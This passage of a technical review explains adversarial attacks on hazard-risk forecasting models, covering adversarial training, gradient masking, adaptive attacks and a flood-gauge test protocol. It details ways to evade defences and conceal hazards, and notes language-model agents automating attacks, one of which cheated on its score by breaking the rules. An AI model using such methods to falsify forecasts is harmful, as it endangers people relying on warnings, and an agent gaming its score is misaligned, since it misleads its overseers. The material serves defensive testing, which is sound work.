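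Most recorded attacks also use simple methods. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case in which two people in China deceived a tax office's facial recognition by feeding it manipulated images in place of the phone camera's view. They then issued false invoices and collected $77 million. The catalogue includes both crimes and tests that security researchers ran, so an entry for a sophisticated technique does not always mean that a criminal has used it.

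These findings are good evidence about phishing and fraud, where crude methods succeed. The argument from cost is weaker for global weather forecasts. Crudely falsifying one station's data has little influence on the forecast and may fail the centre's checks, so an attacker has a reason to make many small, coordinated changes instead. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a setting where the attacker needs a small perturbation, but weather forecasting is plausibly one.

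The lack of recorded cases is also weaker evidence here than it would be for phishing. Amateurs noticed the Paris spikes because they were large. If someone had shifted a forecast with changes inside the normal scatter of the measurements, forecasters would probably have blamed ordinary forecast error, and no incident database would list the attack. We therefore can't infer much from incident records about how often such attacks have happened, though this doesn't make them likely.

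Imgrund and colleagues think the attack is beyond most cybercriminals but would suit states. Some states operate weather satellites, employ people who understand data assimilation, and could gain from an enemy's failure to prepare for a storm. Arif and colleagues cite the 2024 intrusion into roughly ten US telecommunications companies, which investigators linked to China, as a sign of the kinds of systems well-resourced attackers can enter. The intrusion is not evidence that a state would want to falsify weather data.

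A state might decide not to falsify its satellite data to hide a storm. Weather services depend on exchanging measurements, so the state could damage its own forecasts and would risk losing access to other countries' data if they found out. It also could not be sure that hiding the storm would do enough harm to justify this, especially as forecasters can see a large cyclone in satellite images whatever a model predicts. During a war, jamming, decoys and ordinary cyberattacks have more predictable effects. An armed group that wants to hide a minefield has different incentives, because it has no data exchange to lose and may need to suppress only one report.

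## Adversarial training: method, results and costs

Operators cannot check every reading that reaches a hazard-risk predictor, so some falsified data may get through. Adversarial training can reduce the errors this data causes. Throughout training, developers alter the model's inputs by a chosen amount to cause wrong predictions, and adjust its parameters so that alterations of that size have less effect.

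### One training step

In ordinary training, developers look for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. In adversarial training, they look for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed every input for the worse:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with size(δ) ≤ ε ].

Mądry and colleagues made this min-max objective standard. The attacker maximises the loss for each example, and the developer minimises the average of those maxima. No formula gives the maximum for a deep network, so the developer approximates it with PGD. One training step goes as follows:

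1. Take a batch of training examples, such as 64 weather grids and the weather that followed each of them.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each grid to find a perturbation, within the budget, that makes the forecast as wrong as possible.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed grids, using the true outcomes.
4. Change the parameters slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Throw the perturbations away and repeat with the next batch.

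Developers recompute the perturbations because those that caused errors with the old parameters may not do so with the new ones. A model trained on a fixed set of perturbed inputs could become robust to those inputs but remain vulnerable to others.

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, applied adversarial training to a wind farm controller. They trained the controller against a second program that learned to falsify its sensor readings. Of three ways to train the pair, an "arms race" between them worked best. Before this training, the worst falsified readings cut the farm's power by 39% compared with a standard way of running it. Afterwards, the farm produced 7.9% more power than the standard method even in the worst case. Because the program controls turbines rather than predicting a hazard, these figures are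 weak evidence of how much a predictor would gain.

### The linear case

For a linear model with squared error, the attacker's maximum has an exact formula. Let r = y − w·x be the error on the true input. A perturbation changes the error to r − w·δ. If each input can move by at most ε, the largest shift in either direction is, as before, ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. The largest squared error is therefore

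(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)².

Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the true value is 1. The model predicts −0.1, an error of 1.1. With ε = 0.1, the attacker changes the inputs to 0.9 and 2.1. The prediction becomes −0.18, and the error rises to 1.18 (1.1 + 0.1 × 0.8). One training step on the perturbed inputs, with a step size of 0.01, moves the weights to about 0.52 and −0.25. The worst-case error falls to 1.06, and the attacker then has to recompute the perturbation for the new weights.

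Multiplying out the formula gives r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁². The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the other two penalise the total absolute size of the weights. Using an input lowers this loss only if it improves the prediction by more than it increases how far an attacker can shift it, so training tends to set the weights of weakly informative inputs to exactly zero.

If the developer instead adds random noise, moving each input up or down by ε at random, the average squared error is r² + ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). The table compares two invented models with ε = 0.1. For simplicity, each model makes an error of the same size on every example.

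| Model | Squared error, true inputs | With random noise | With the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input with weight 1 (error 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 100 inputs with weight 0.1 each (error 0.3) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.69 |

Training on noise would favour the 100-input model, which is more accurate both with and without noise. Noise adds exactly 0.01 to the squared error of both models, so training on it does not show which is more vulnerable. Adversarial training would favour the single-input model, although its squared error on true inputs is almost three times as large.

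### Why noise is a poor substitute

Deep networks also tolerate random noise better than attacks of the same size. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, changed every input to FourCastNet by 0.05, or roughly 5%. Choosing the direction of each change at random left the forecasts about as accurate as usual, but following the sign of the gradient increased the errors and produced wind patterns that did not occur. They also tested an image classifier, which scored 89% on both clean and noisy pictures but 18% after a single gradient step of the same size.

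These results show how rarely random noise hits on a harmful direction, so training on noise would seldom expose a model to the perturbations an attacker would choose. They do not test noise training itself, because both models had gone through ordinary training.

A single gradient step can also miss the worst perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested a physics model whose only input was a temperature, which an attacker could raise or lower by a fixed amount. At one temperature, random changes did more harm than the gradient attack, because the gradient pointed in one direction and the larger error was slightly further away in the other. Training against a one-step attack may therefore prepare the model for the wrong perturbations. PGD with several random starting points is less likely to miss the worst one.

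Some developers train models on data containing the noise they expect a particular attacker to use. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) describes this method for infrastructure forecasts. It can help if the developers guess correctly, but the attacker can use different noise.

### Choices for a hazard-risk predictor

Developers have to decide which inputs the imagined attacker may change, and by how much. If each input has its own limit εᵢ, the penalty on the weights depends on ε₁|w₁| + … + εₙ|wₙ|. On a landmine map, an attacker can hardly falsify the slope of a field, so the limit for slope could be zero, while the limit for reported incidents would be large. Training with these limits would shift weight from incident reports to terrain. The predictor would be harder to fool, but it would make less use of incident reports, its most informative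 input.

The kind of limit on the attacker can matter more than its size. Suppose the attacker can change only one input, but by up to 1 instead of 0.1. The score can then shift by at most the largest single weight. The single-input model in the table has a worst-case squared error of (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25, and the 100-input model has (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16, so the 100-input model is now the better choice. Training against tiny changes to every input can therefore make a predictor more vulnerable to someone who deletes one report.

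Adversarial training is also harder when the hazard is rare. In the Colombian data, only 1.6% of cells contained a mined area, so about one in five random batches of 100 cells would contain none. Nearly all the perturbations in training would raise the scores of safe cells, and the model would learn little about resisting perturbations that lower the scores of mined ones. Developers can put more mined cells into each batch, but they then have to correct the finished model's scores, which would otherwise be too high.

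They can also give more weight to errors in one direction. In the invented storm example, concealing a storm cost 90 and a false alarm cost 10, so a developer might multiply the squared error by 9 whenever the forecast is too low. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower the forecast by up to one unit. If the forecast is exactly right, the attacker can do the most damage by lowering it one unit, for a loss of 9. If it is half a unit too high, the attacker can make it half a unit too low or one and a half units too high, and both give a loss of 2.25, the smallest worst-case loss for any starting forecast. Training therefore pushes the model to overestimate the hazard by half the distance the attacker can move the forecast, which causes more false alarms even when nobody is attacking.

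The developer must also decide which outcome the model should predict for a perturbed input. The standard objective keeps the original outcome y. This is correct for falsified data, since a false satellite reading does not change the weather, but it also trains the model to ignore real differences of the same size.

Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, proposes an alternative for networks that imitate a numerical solver, a program that computes the answer from physical equations. Both programs receive the perturbed input, and the attacker maximises the difference between them:

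size of ( f(x + δ) − G(x + δ) ), where G is the solver.

A network that copied the solver perfectly would have a loss of zero, even if its output changed greatly when the input was perturbed. In one fluid-flow example, an attack raised the difference between the network's output and the solver's from 34.8 to 263.9. Training on inputs perturbed in this way improved both accuracy and robustness in tests on standard physical equations, so developers in this setting do not have to sacrifice one for the other.

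The method that Sun proposes corrects a fragile model, but it would not stop an attacker from exploiting real sensitivity.

### An early test on wind-power forecasts

The 2023 study by Heinrich and colleagues, whose three attack objectives were described earlier, is the most complete published test of adversarial training on a critical forecasting task. It is an early result and concerns electricity rather than a hazard, but its models use weather forecasts, and the larger one takes weather maps as input, much as a storm predictor would.

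Two kinds of network were trained to forecast wind power for the next eight hours. The map-based network forecasts output for the whole of Germany. For each hour, it receives five 100 × 85 maps of predicted wind speed, or 42,500 values in all. The time-series network forecasts a single wind farm's output from 12 hours of past output and the predicted wind speeds at that site. A separate copy was trained for each of ten farms in Australia.

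The attacker could change each wind speed by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 m/s. Heinrich and colleagues chose this limit because such a change should never alter the output of a common type of turbine by more than 10% of its capacity. For adversarial training, they perturbed every training example with 100 steps of untargeted PGD and trained only on the perturbed examples.

The table shows the average error as a percentage of installed capacity. The noise test used the most damaging of 100 random perturbations.

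| Network and training | No attack | Noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-based, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Map-based, adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
| Time-series, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Time-series, adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

The limit of 10% of capacity provides a check that the attacks on global weather models lacked. If the map-based network had responded to wind as turbines do, the attack could have raised its error to about 15% at most. It raised the error to 46%, so the ordinary network was fragile in a way that noise had not revealed. Adversarial training removed most of that fragility.

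The time-series network gained little from adversarial training because it was already fairly robust. The attacker had to change the input wind speeds by up to 3 standard deviations, or roughly 10 m/s, to bring one of its forecasts close to a chosen target. The altered wind speeds often rose and fell with the false power forecast, which suggests that the network was responding reasonably to false data. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the map-based network was more vulnerable because it has far more inputs. The two networks also differ in design, country and task, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

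Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. For the map-based network, it raises the error by 0.98 points when there is no attack and lowers it by 38.41 points when there is one. It therefore reduces the average error if attackers alter more than about 2.5% of forecasts. For the time-series network, it does so only if they alter more than half. A grid operator who fears one disastrous error more than many small ones might still use adversarial training below these rates.

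### What the robustness scores measure

An attack can ruin a forecast without producing the one the attacker wanted. Heinrich and colleagues therefore defined two scores, each between 0 (very vulnerable) and 1 (very robust), and combined them into a third.

- The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) measures how much the error grows. It equals exp(1 − error under attack / error without attack), with a maximum of 1. If the error doubles, the PRS is 0.37.
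- The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) measures how far the forecast moves towards the attacker's target. It equals exp(1 − distance to the target before the attack / distance after it), again with a maximum of 1. If the attacker halves the distance, the DRS is 0.37.
- The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is normally the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × PRS × DRS / (PRS + DRS). It is low if either score is low.

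The targeted attacks aimed at four false patterns, such as steadily rising output, and the semi-targeted attacks aimed to push the forecast into one of four ranges. The table gives the lowest and highest average TARS in each set of four.

| Network and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Map-based, targeted | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Map-based, semi-targeted | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |
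| Time-series, targeted | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Time-series, semi-targeted | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 |

Training against untargeted attacks thus also protected the map-based network against targeted attacks, although these still succeeded on some individual forecasts.

The PRS favours inaccurate models because it measures the damage from an attack relative to the model's ordinary error. An attack that adds 5 points to an error of 5.24 gives a PRS of 0.39, while the same increase on an error of 12.90 gives 0.68. Part of the time-series network's high score therefore comes from its larger ordinary error. The errors in percent of capacity are a better guide to the damage an attack would do.

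The study does not show whether adversarial training protects against larger changes or other kinds of attack. Heinrich and colleagues trained and tested the networks at the same limit of 0.15 standard deviations. They tried larger changes on only one example, with the ordinarily trained time-series network. All their attacks used PGD or random noise.

### What adversarial training costs

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one ordinary training update. Training with 10 steps per example therefore takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, and 100 steps takes about 101 times as much, which turns a one-hour run into a four-day run. The defender has to repeat these steps each time an example comes up in training, while the attacker only needs to perturb the inputs that matter. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy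 Machine Learning*, also finds that attackers can often produce adversarial examples in linear time, which gives them a computing advantage over defenders.

Developers can make do with fewer training examples by choosing them more carefully. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) reports that training on perturbed inputs helps networks that imitate physics solvers, but that concentrating on inputs where attacks succeed requires far fewer examples. This targeted training, together with a step that removes noise from the input, reduced the combined error on a simple one-dimensional flow equation by 87%, to 2.04%. The result is preliminary, and a weather grid is far more complicated.

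Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered data. In the wind-power study, it raised the map-based network's error by 19% and the time-series network's by 3%. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes another study, of solar and wind forecasts, in which adversarial training also increased robustness but reduced accuracy. The paper cites work showing that wind forecasts are most vulnerable when winds are strong. A storm predictor would need protection in those same conditions, which are rare in the training data.

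Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Partway through training, a network's error on attacked test images stops falling and starts to rise, even though its error on attacked training images keeps falling. The network is memorising how to resist attacks on the particular images it has seen. Rice and colleagues found that stopping training before the test error rose gave about as much robustness as nearly all the refinements of adversarial training published by then.

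To find that moment, developers need to set aside some data and attack it regularly during training. Heinrich and colleagues stopped once the error on their validation data had not improved for 15 passes through the training data. This rule catches robust overfitting only if the validation data are also attacked. That check is harder with hazard data because, with only a few dozen severe storms or landslides to set aside, the measured error under attack may rise or fall by chance.

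Adversarial training also protects less well under conditions that differ from those used in training. The single-input model in the earlier table has a worst-case squared error of 0.36 at a budget of 0.1, but 2.25 at a budget of 1. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, a paper on forecasting electricity demand, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) favour other defences because adversarial training can require substantial resources for large forecasting models and can overfit to known kinds of attack.

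### Balancing accuracy and robustness

Developers do not have to train only on perturbed inputs. A simple compromise is to minimise a weighted average,

λ × (loss on the perturbed input) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the true input),

where λ = 0 is ordinary training and λ = 1 is the method used in the wind-power study.

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), separates the two aims differently. It adds together the ordinary loss and a penalty for any change in the output:

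L(f(x), y) + β × max D(f(x), f(x + δ)), over all δ within the budget.

D measures the difference between two outputs. For classifiers, it is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a numerical forecast, it could be the squared difference. The ordinary loss deals with cases where the classifier is already wrong on the true input, while the penalty deals with cases where it is right but an attacker could change its answer. These are the two ways a classifier can fail under attack.

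For the linear model with squared differences, the TRADES objective is r² + βε²‖w‖₁². With β = 1, the single-input model scores 0.26 and the 100-input model 1.09, so minimising the objective selects the single-input model. With β = 0.1, the scores are 0.25 and 0.19, so it selects the 100-input model. The two models tie at β ≈ 0.16. A developer chooses β to set how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

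The penalty does not depend on the true outcome, so it discourages correct responses to small input changes as well as mistaken ones. This is usually harmless for photographs, because a tiny change to the image does not change what it shows. In weather, small disturbances can grow, and a large β would suppress that growth in the model's predictions.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that no fixed weighting of the loss on true inputs and the loss on perturbed inputs gives the best balance. When the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's parameters point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and training can get stuck. Xue and colleagues prove that the upper limit on this conflict grows with the square of the perturbation budget.

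At each step, the method compares the directions of the gradients for true and perturbed inputs. If they are close enough, it uses only the gradient for true inputs. Otherwise, it adds just enough of that gradient to the one for perturbed inputs to bring the sum within a set angle of the gradient for true inputs. When the two gradients are equal in length and at right angles, a typical setting adds 1.33 times the gradient for true inputs.

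With a budget of 8/255 of the brightness range, the method raised one image network's accuracy on clean pictures from 82% to 87% compared with a fixed weighting. The network's accuracy under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, rose from 40% to 63%.

Xue and colleagues' tests probably overstate the robustness of both methods. They quadrupled the budget to 32/255 for a larger network trained with the fixed weighting. A single gradient step then reduced its accuracy to 9%, but the multi-step attacks PGD and AutoPGD left it at 54% and 25%. Multi-step attacks should do at least as much damage as a single step, so these two were evidently not working properly. The improvement may be real, but these figures cannot establish how large it is.

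Public leaderboards reduce this problem by running the same strong attacks on every model. RobustBench does this for image classifiers. In 2024, a decade after the first adversarial training experiments, its best models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, classified about 94% of clean images correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, which allows only changes that people hardly notice, they classified about 74 to 75% correctly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best accuracy under attack was about 60% with half that budget. Later models may have done better.

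Landmine maps and violence forecasts use tabular data rather than images. TabularBench, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy introduced in 2024, compares more than 200 neural networks on tables from finance, healthcare and computer security. Its attacks must keep each row plausible; for instance, a part can't exceed the total. Attacks on a conflict predictor would need the same kind of rule, since an attacker who adds a false clash to a district's record must also change its monthly count. The benchmark includes no landmine or conflict data, so its rankings may not apply to predictors trained on such data.

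### Global weather models

Imgrund and colleagues, who attacked GenCast, consider adversarial training of leading weather models "likely prohibitively expensive" or harmful to accuracy. They did not test either claim.

The training time depends on which attack the developers train against. GenCast's ordinary training uses one denoising step per training example. The full attack on a two-day forecast needs 50 rounds of eight denoising steps, or 400 steps per example. If ordinary training took a week, training against this attack would take almost eight years on the same computers. Using the attack only for the last 1% of training would reduce the total to about five weeks, which would be feasible for a large company, but nobody has shown that such a short period would be enough.

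Developers could also attack one denoising step at a time during training. With ten PGD steps, a week of training would become 11 weeks. However, this method resembles the single-noise-level shortcut, which achieved only 34% to 72% of the full attack's effect on GenCast, so a model trained this way might still be vulnerable to the full attack. "Prohibitively expensive" therefore fairly describes the most thorough method, but not every version.

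Sun's proposed method would preserve the model's correct responses, but it needs a new physics-based forecast for every attack step. Based on the computing time Selz and Craig used for their coarse ICON forecasts, a 12-hour forecast takes about 100 processor-core hours. Ten attack steps on each of 10,000 training examples would take about 10 million core hours, plus the time needed to compute the solver's gradients.

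The loss of accuracy is a more serious concern. Forecasting centres adopt learned models partly because they are more accurate, and a 19% increase in error, as in the wind-power study, could cancel that advantage. Global weather models already respond too little to small disturbances, and standard adversarial training would make them respond even less. But the map-based networks that showed the 19% increase had only about five months of training data each, and a model trained on decades of data might lose less accuracy.

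A search of research papers found no adversarially trained global weather model published since Imgrund and colleagues raised the question in 2025, though companies may have tried it without publishing. The closest published work is on networks that imitate physics solvers, a family that includes FourCastNet's design, but those experiments used far smaller problems.

Partial robustness would still be useful. Imgrund and colleagues point out that a more robust model would force an attacker to add more noise, which weather centres could detect more easily. They also recommend that developers routinely test new weather models against attacks.

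Only those who control a model's parameters can use adversarial training on it. Shi and colleagues assume that an energy operator cannot alter the large forecasting model it uses, and many aid agencies are in the same position. The Malagasy Red Cross, for example, acts on forecasts from weather centres and has no model of its own.

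## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The wind-power study tested its networks with PGD, the same attack it had used to train them, but a real attacker may choose another method. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs an attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that the attacker does this after every detail of the defence is settled, and is limited only by the threat model.

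### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a predictor puts a town's flood risk at 2%, and the town evacuates at 10%. No test can try every perturbation within the budget, so if the best one an attack finds raises the score to 6%, another could still raise it to 50% and trigger an evacuation. A test with a fixed attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one success to break a defence, whereas its developers have to show that no attack can succeed.

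### Gradient masking

The bound can be far from the true value when a defence interferes with the gradient. For example, the earlier predictor had 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.2, and a budget of 0.2 was enough to raise a 2% risk to 53%. Its developers now round every input to the nearest 0.5 before it reaches the model, hoping to erase small perturbations.

A very small change to an input no longer changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it starts. The predicted risk remains at 2% if PGD starts from the true input, and is typically between 1.3% and 3.1% if it starts from a random point within the budget, so the defence appears to work.

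The defence does not remove the adversarial examples. The points where rounding switches from one value to the next are 0.5 apart, so about 40 of the 100 inputs are within 0.2 of the next switch upwards. Raising those inputs by 0.2 raises each of their rounded values by 0.5. The log-odds rise by 40 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4, the same as without the defence, and the risk is again 53%.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The attacker has no useful gradient, but the model is as vulnerable as before. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. Some defences include steps, such as rounding, that have no usable gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. In others, a long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode. A weather model that runs for dozens of steps could have this last problem without anyone intending it.

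Several results should make a tester suspect masking:

- One gradient step does more damage than many small ones, as happened with the larger image network in the study by Xue and colleagues.
- An attack that sees only the outputs beats one that uses the gradient.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed.
- A much larger budget hardly helps the attacker.
- Some attacks fail even when the size of the perturbation is unlimited.

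### Four ways around it

The simplest remedy is to approximate the gradient. The attacker computes the score with the rounding in place, but the gradient as if the rounding were absent. In the example, every input then has a slope of 0.2, so PGD raises them all and reaches 53%. Athalye and colleagues used this method against a published defence that rounded the brightness of pixels.

If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs:

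average gradient ≈ (1/k) × (gradient in run 1 + … + gradient in run k).

One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had dismissed a stronger attack that covered more of the possible variations as "computationally *impossible*", and the network was still 32.8% accurate under their own best attack. An attack that averaged over the random variations reduced its accuracy to zero. The attack on GenCast also drew fresh noise in every round to average over randomness.

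A third option is to train a substitute model that has a usable gradient, as Deng and colleagues did for the cyclone tracker.

The attacker can also search without gradients. In the rounding example, the one-input-at-a-time search described earlier finds all 40 useful changes in 100 queries. The search would need many more queries against a model whose inputs interact.

### The record of broken defences

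Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

After that, most developers began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and needed no new techniques.

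These were mostly image classifiers, so the counts don't give a failure rate for hazard-risk predictors. They do show that a developer's own test can be very unreliable. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, partly because of weak testing.

### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that need no tuning, to make it harder to test a defence too weakly. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

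The table shows why the attacks need to differ. It gives results for a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, a design its developers chose to mask gradients. The network classified 79.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

| Attack | How it searches | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, usual loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 40.0% |
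| AutoPGD, new loss | The same, with a loss designed for very confident networks | 32.3% |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the class | 79.3% |
| Square | Random search without gradients | 20.4% |
| All four combined | Any success counts | 18.5% |

FAB failed completely, and the attack without gradients did best.

AutoPGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving it, AutoPGD continues from the best point so far.

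The new loss solves a numerical problem. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one network, accuracy under AutoPGD was 79.7% with the usual loss and 41.2% with the new one.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is still a standard test for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its results for 98 robust networks from a leaderboard that uses it.

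A tester can't run AutoAttack unchanged on a hazard-risk predictor that outputs a single score, because the attack's new loss compares the scores of several classes. The tester can instead attack the log-odds directly. Using the log-odds rather than the probability matters most when the attack is meant to hide a hazard. Once the log-odds exceed about 17, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, and its gradient becomes zero. An attack on the probability would then fail to hide a predicted flood, even if a small perturbation could hide it.

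### Why adversarial training held up better

Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not rely on masked gradients. Both were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for them. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network only from the published 47% to 44%.

Adversarial training reduces the damage perturbations do, rather than making them harder to find. The gradient stays useful to an attacker, so a test with PGD comes close to the worst case. The claims made for the method were also more modest than those made for many other defences. A classifier that is wrong on 56% of attacked images is far from secure, and the result applies only to the kind of perturbation used in training.

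The attack used in training also has to be strong. One defence encoded each brightness value as a string of zeros and ones and used adversarial training with an attack adapted to the encoding. Its developers measured 80% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues used a stronger attack to reduce accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in other combined defences.

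### Software agents that write the attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence required its own analysis. That analysis took expert time, which gave obscure systems some protection.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents built on language models could break defences against adversarial examples. An attack succeeded if it cut a classifier's accuracy to less than half. Together, the best agents broke 87% of the defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code.

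In an earlier version of the study, the best agent got 31 of 51 original defences to run in the required form, computed gradients for 22, and broke 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right remedy. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written with an outdated software library. Carlini and colleagues report that the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. At the lower price, breaking a defence would cost about $5 even if only one attempt in ten succeeded.

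Language models have improved greatly since then, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. They mostly recombined and tuned known methods, and did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. In *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025), language models designed attacks on image classifiers that outperformed hand-made attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated adaptive attacks on ten defences for software agents. Fixed tests had often overstated how much protection these defences gave, but a few still worked against the adaptive attacks.

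None of these studies attacked a hazard-risk predictor, but agents should make attacks on those cheaper too. Few experts would have spent weeks attacking a single district's flood model, whereas an agent might try it for a few dollars. The attacker would still need a way to alter the readings, and an agent that writes algorithms doesn't provide one.

Developers can use the same agents before they release a model, and *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum test for any new defence. Someone has to check the results, though, because one agent in that study ran out of real improvements and began to cheat on its score, partly by making its changes longer than the rules allowed. An agent that similarly exceeded the perturbation budget would make a flood model look more vulnerable than it is.

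### A test protocol

Much of the protocol below comes from the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The protocol adapts that checklist to hazards by testing attacks in both directions and focusing on a decision threshold.

1. Write down the threat model.
2. Attack in both directions, to cause a false alarm and to conceal a hazard.
3. Vary the budget, and report the smallest one that crosses the decision threshold.
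4. Attack the whole pipeline, from the raw readings to the decision.
5. Add attacks unlike those used in training.
6. Repeat the test after every retraining.

An invented flood predictor illustrates what testers can learn from each step. It estimates the probability that a river will flood a town within 48 hours, and the town opens its shelters when the estimate reaches 20%. Its inputs include the past day's rainfall at five gauges. A contractor runs four of them, and each extra millimetre recorded at any of the four raises the predicted log-odds of a flood by 0.03. The town owns the fifth gauge, which is upstream, and each extra millimetre recorded there raises the log-odds by 0.04.

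Before the model runs, a screening program compares each gauge's reading with the average of the other four. If the two differ by more than 25 mm, the program replaces the reading with that average.

In the threat model, the attacker works for the contractor, knows the model and the screening rule, and can falsify only the readings from the contractor's four gauges. The budget is the largest change the attacker can make to any one gauge's reading, and no reading can fall below zero.

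The tester picks two past days to test both directions. On the calm day, all five gauges read 10 mm and the predicted risk is 4%. On the flood day, the contractor's gauges read 40 mm, the upstream gauge reads 60 mm, and the predicted risk is 60%. Both risks are 1.79 from the threshold in log-odds, so any difference between the two directions must come from elsewhere in the pipeline.

The table gives the smallest change per gauge that crosses the threshold.

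| What the attacker changes | False alarm | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Four gauges, model alone | 14.9 mm | 14.9 mm |
| Four gauges, whole pipeline | 14.9 mm | 6.2 mm |
| Two gauges, whole pipeline | 29.9 mm | 12.4 mm |
| One gauge, whole pipeline | just over 100 mm | impossible |

In the model alone, the four gauges together move the log-odds by 0.12 per millimetre, so the attacker must lower them by 14.9 mm to achieve the 1.79 drop that reaches the threshold. In the full pipeline, the screening rule reduces this to 6.2 mm, still without any change to the town's gauge. The four gauges then read 33.8 mm, which is 26.2 mm below the upstream gauge, so the program rejects the accurate reading of 60 mm and replaces it with 33.8 mm. The false readings lower the log-odds by 0.74 and the replacement lowers them by another 1.05, which is enough to reach the threshold.

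Testing only the model would have overstated the budget needed for concealment by a factor of 2.4. Similarly, Deng and colleagues attacked GraphCast and the cyclone tracker together because planners act on the storm's track rather than the weather maps.

Testing at a single budget can also mislead. With changes of 5 mm, the screening program still accepts the upstream gauge and the predicted risk falls only from 60% to 45%, so the predictor looks fairly robust. Just above 5 mm, the predicted risk drops to 23%. A full report would give the risk at many budgets and compare the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds with ordinary gauge errors. If neighbouring gauges often disagree by 6 mm, nobody would notice this attack.

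The tester should report these budgets in millimetres rather than rely on a general robustness score. Meyers found that common robustness metrics are poor predictors of how models perform against real attacks.

The developers trained the model against small changes to all four gauges, so the tester also tries large changes to fewer gauges. Changing two gauges is enough to reverse the decision on whether to open the shelters, in either direction. If the attacker changes only one, the lowest predicted risk they can reach on the flood day is 34%, so the shelters still open.

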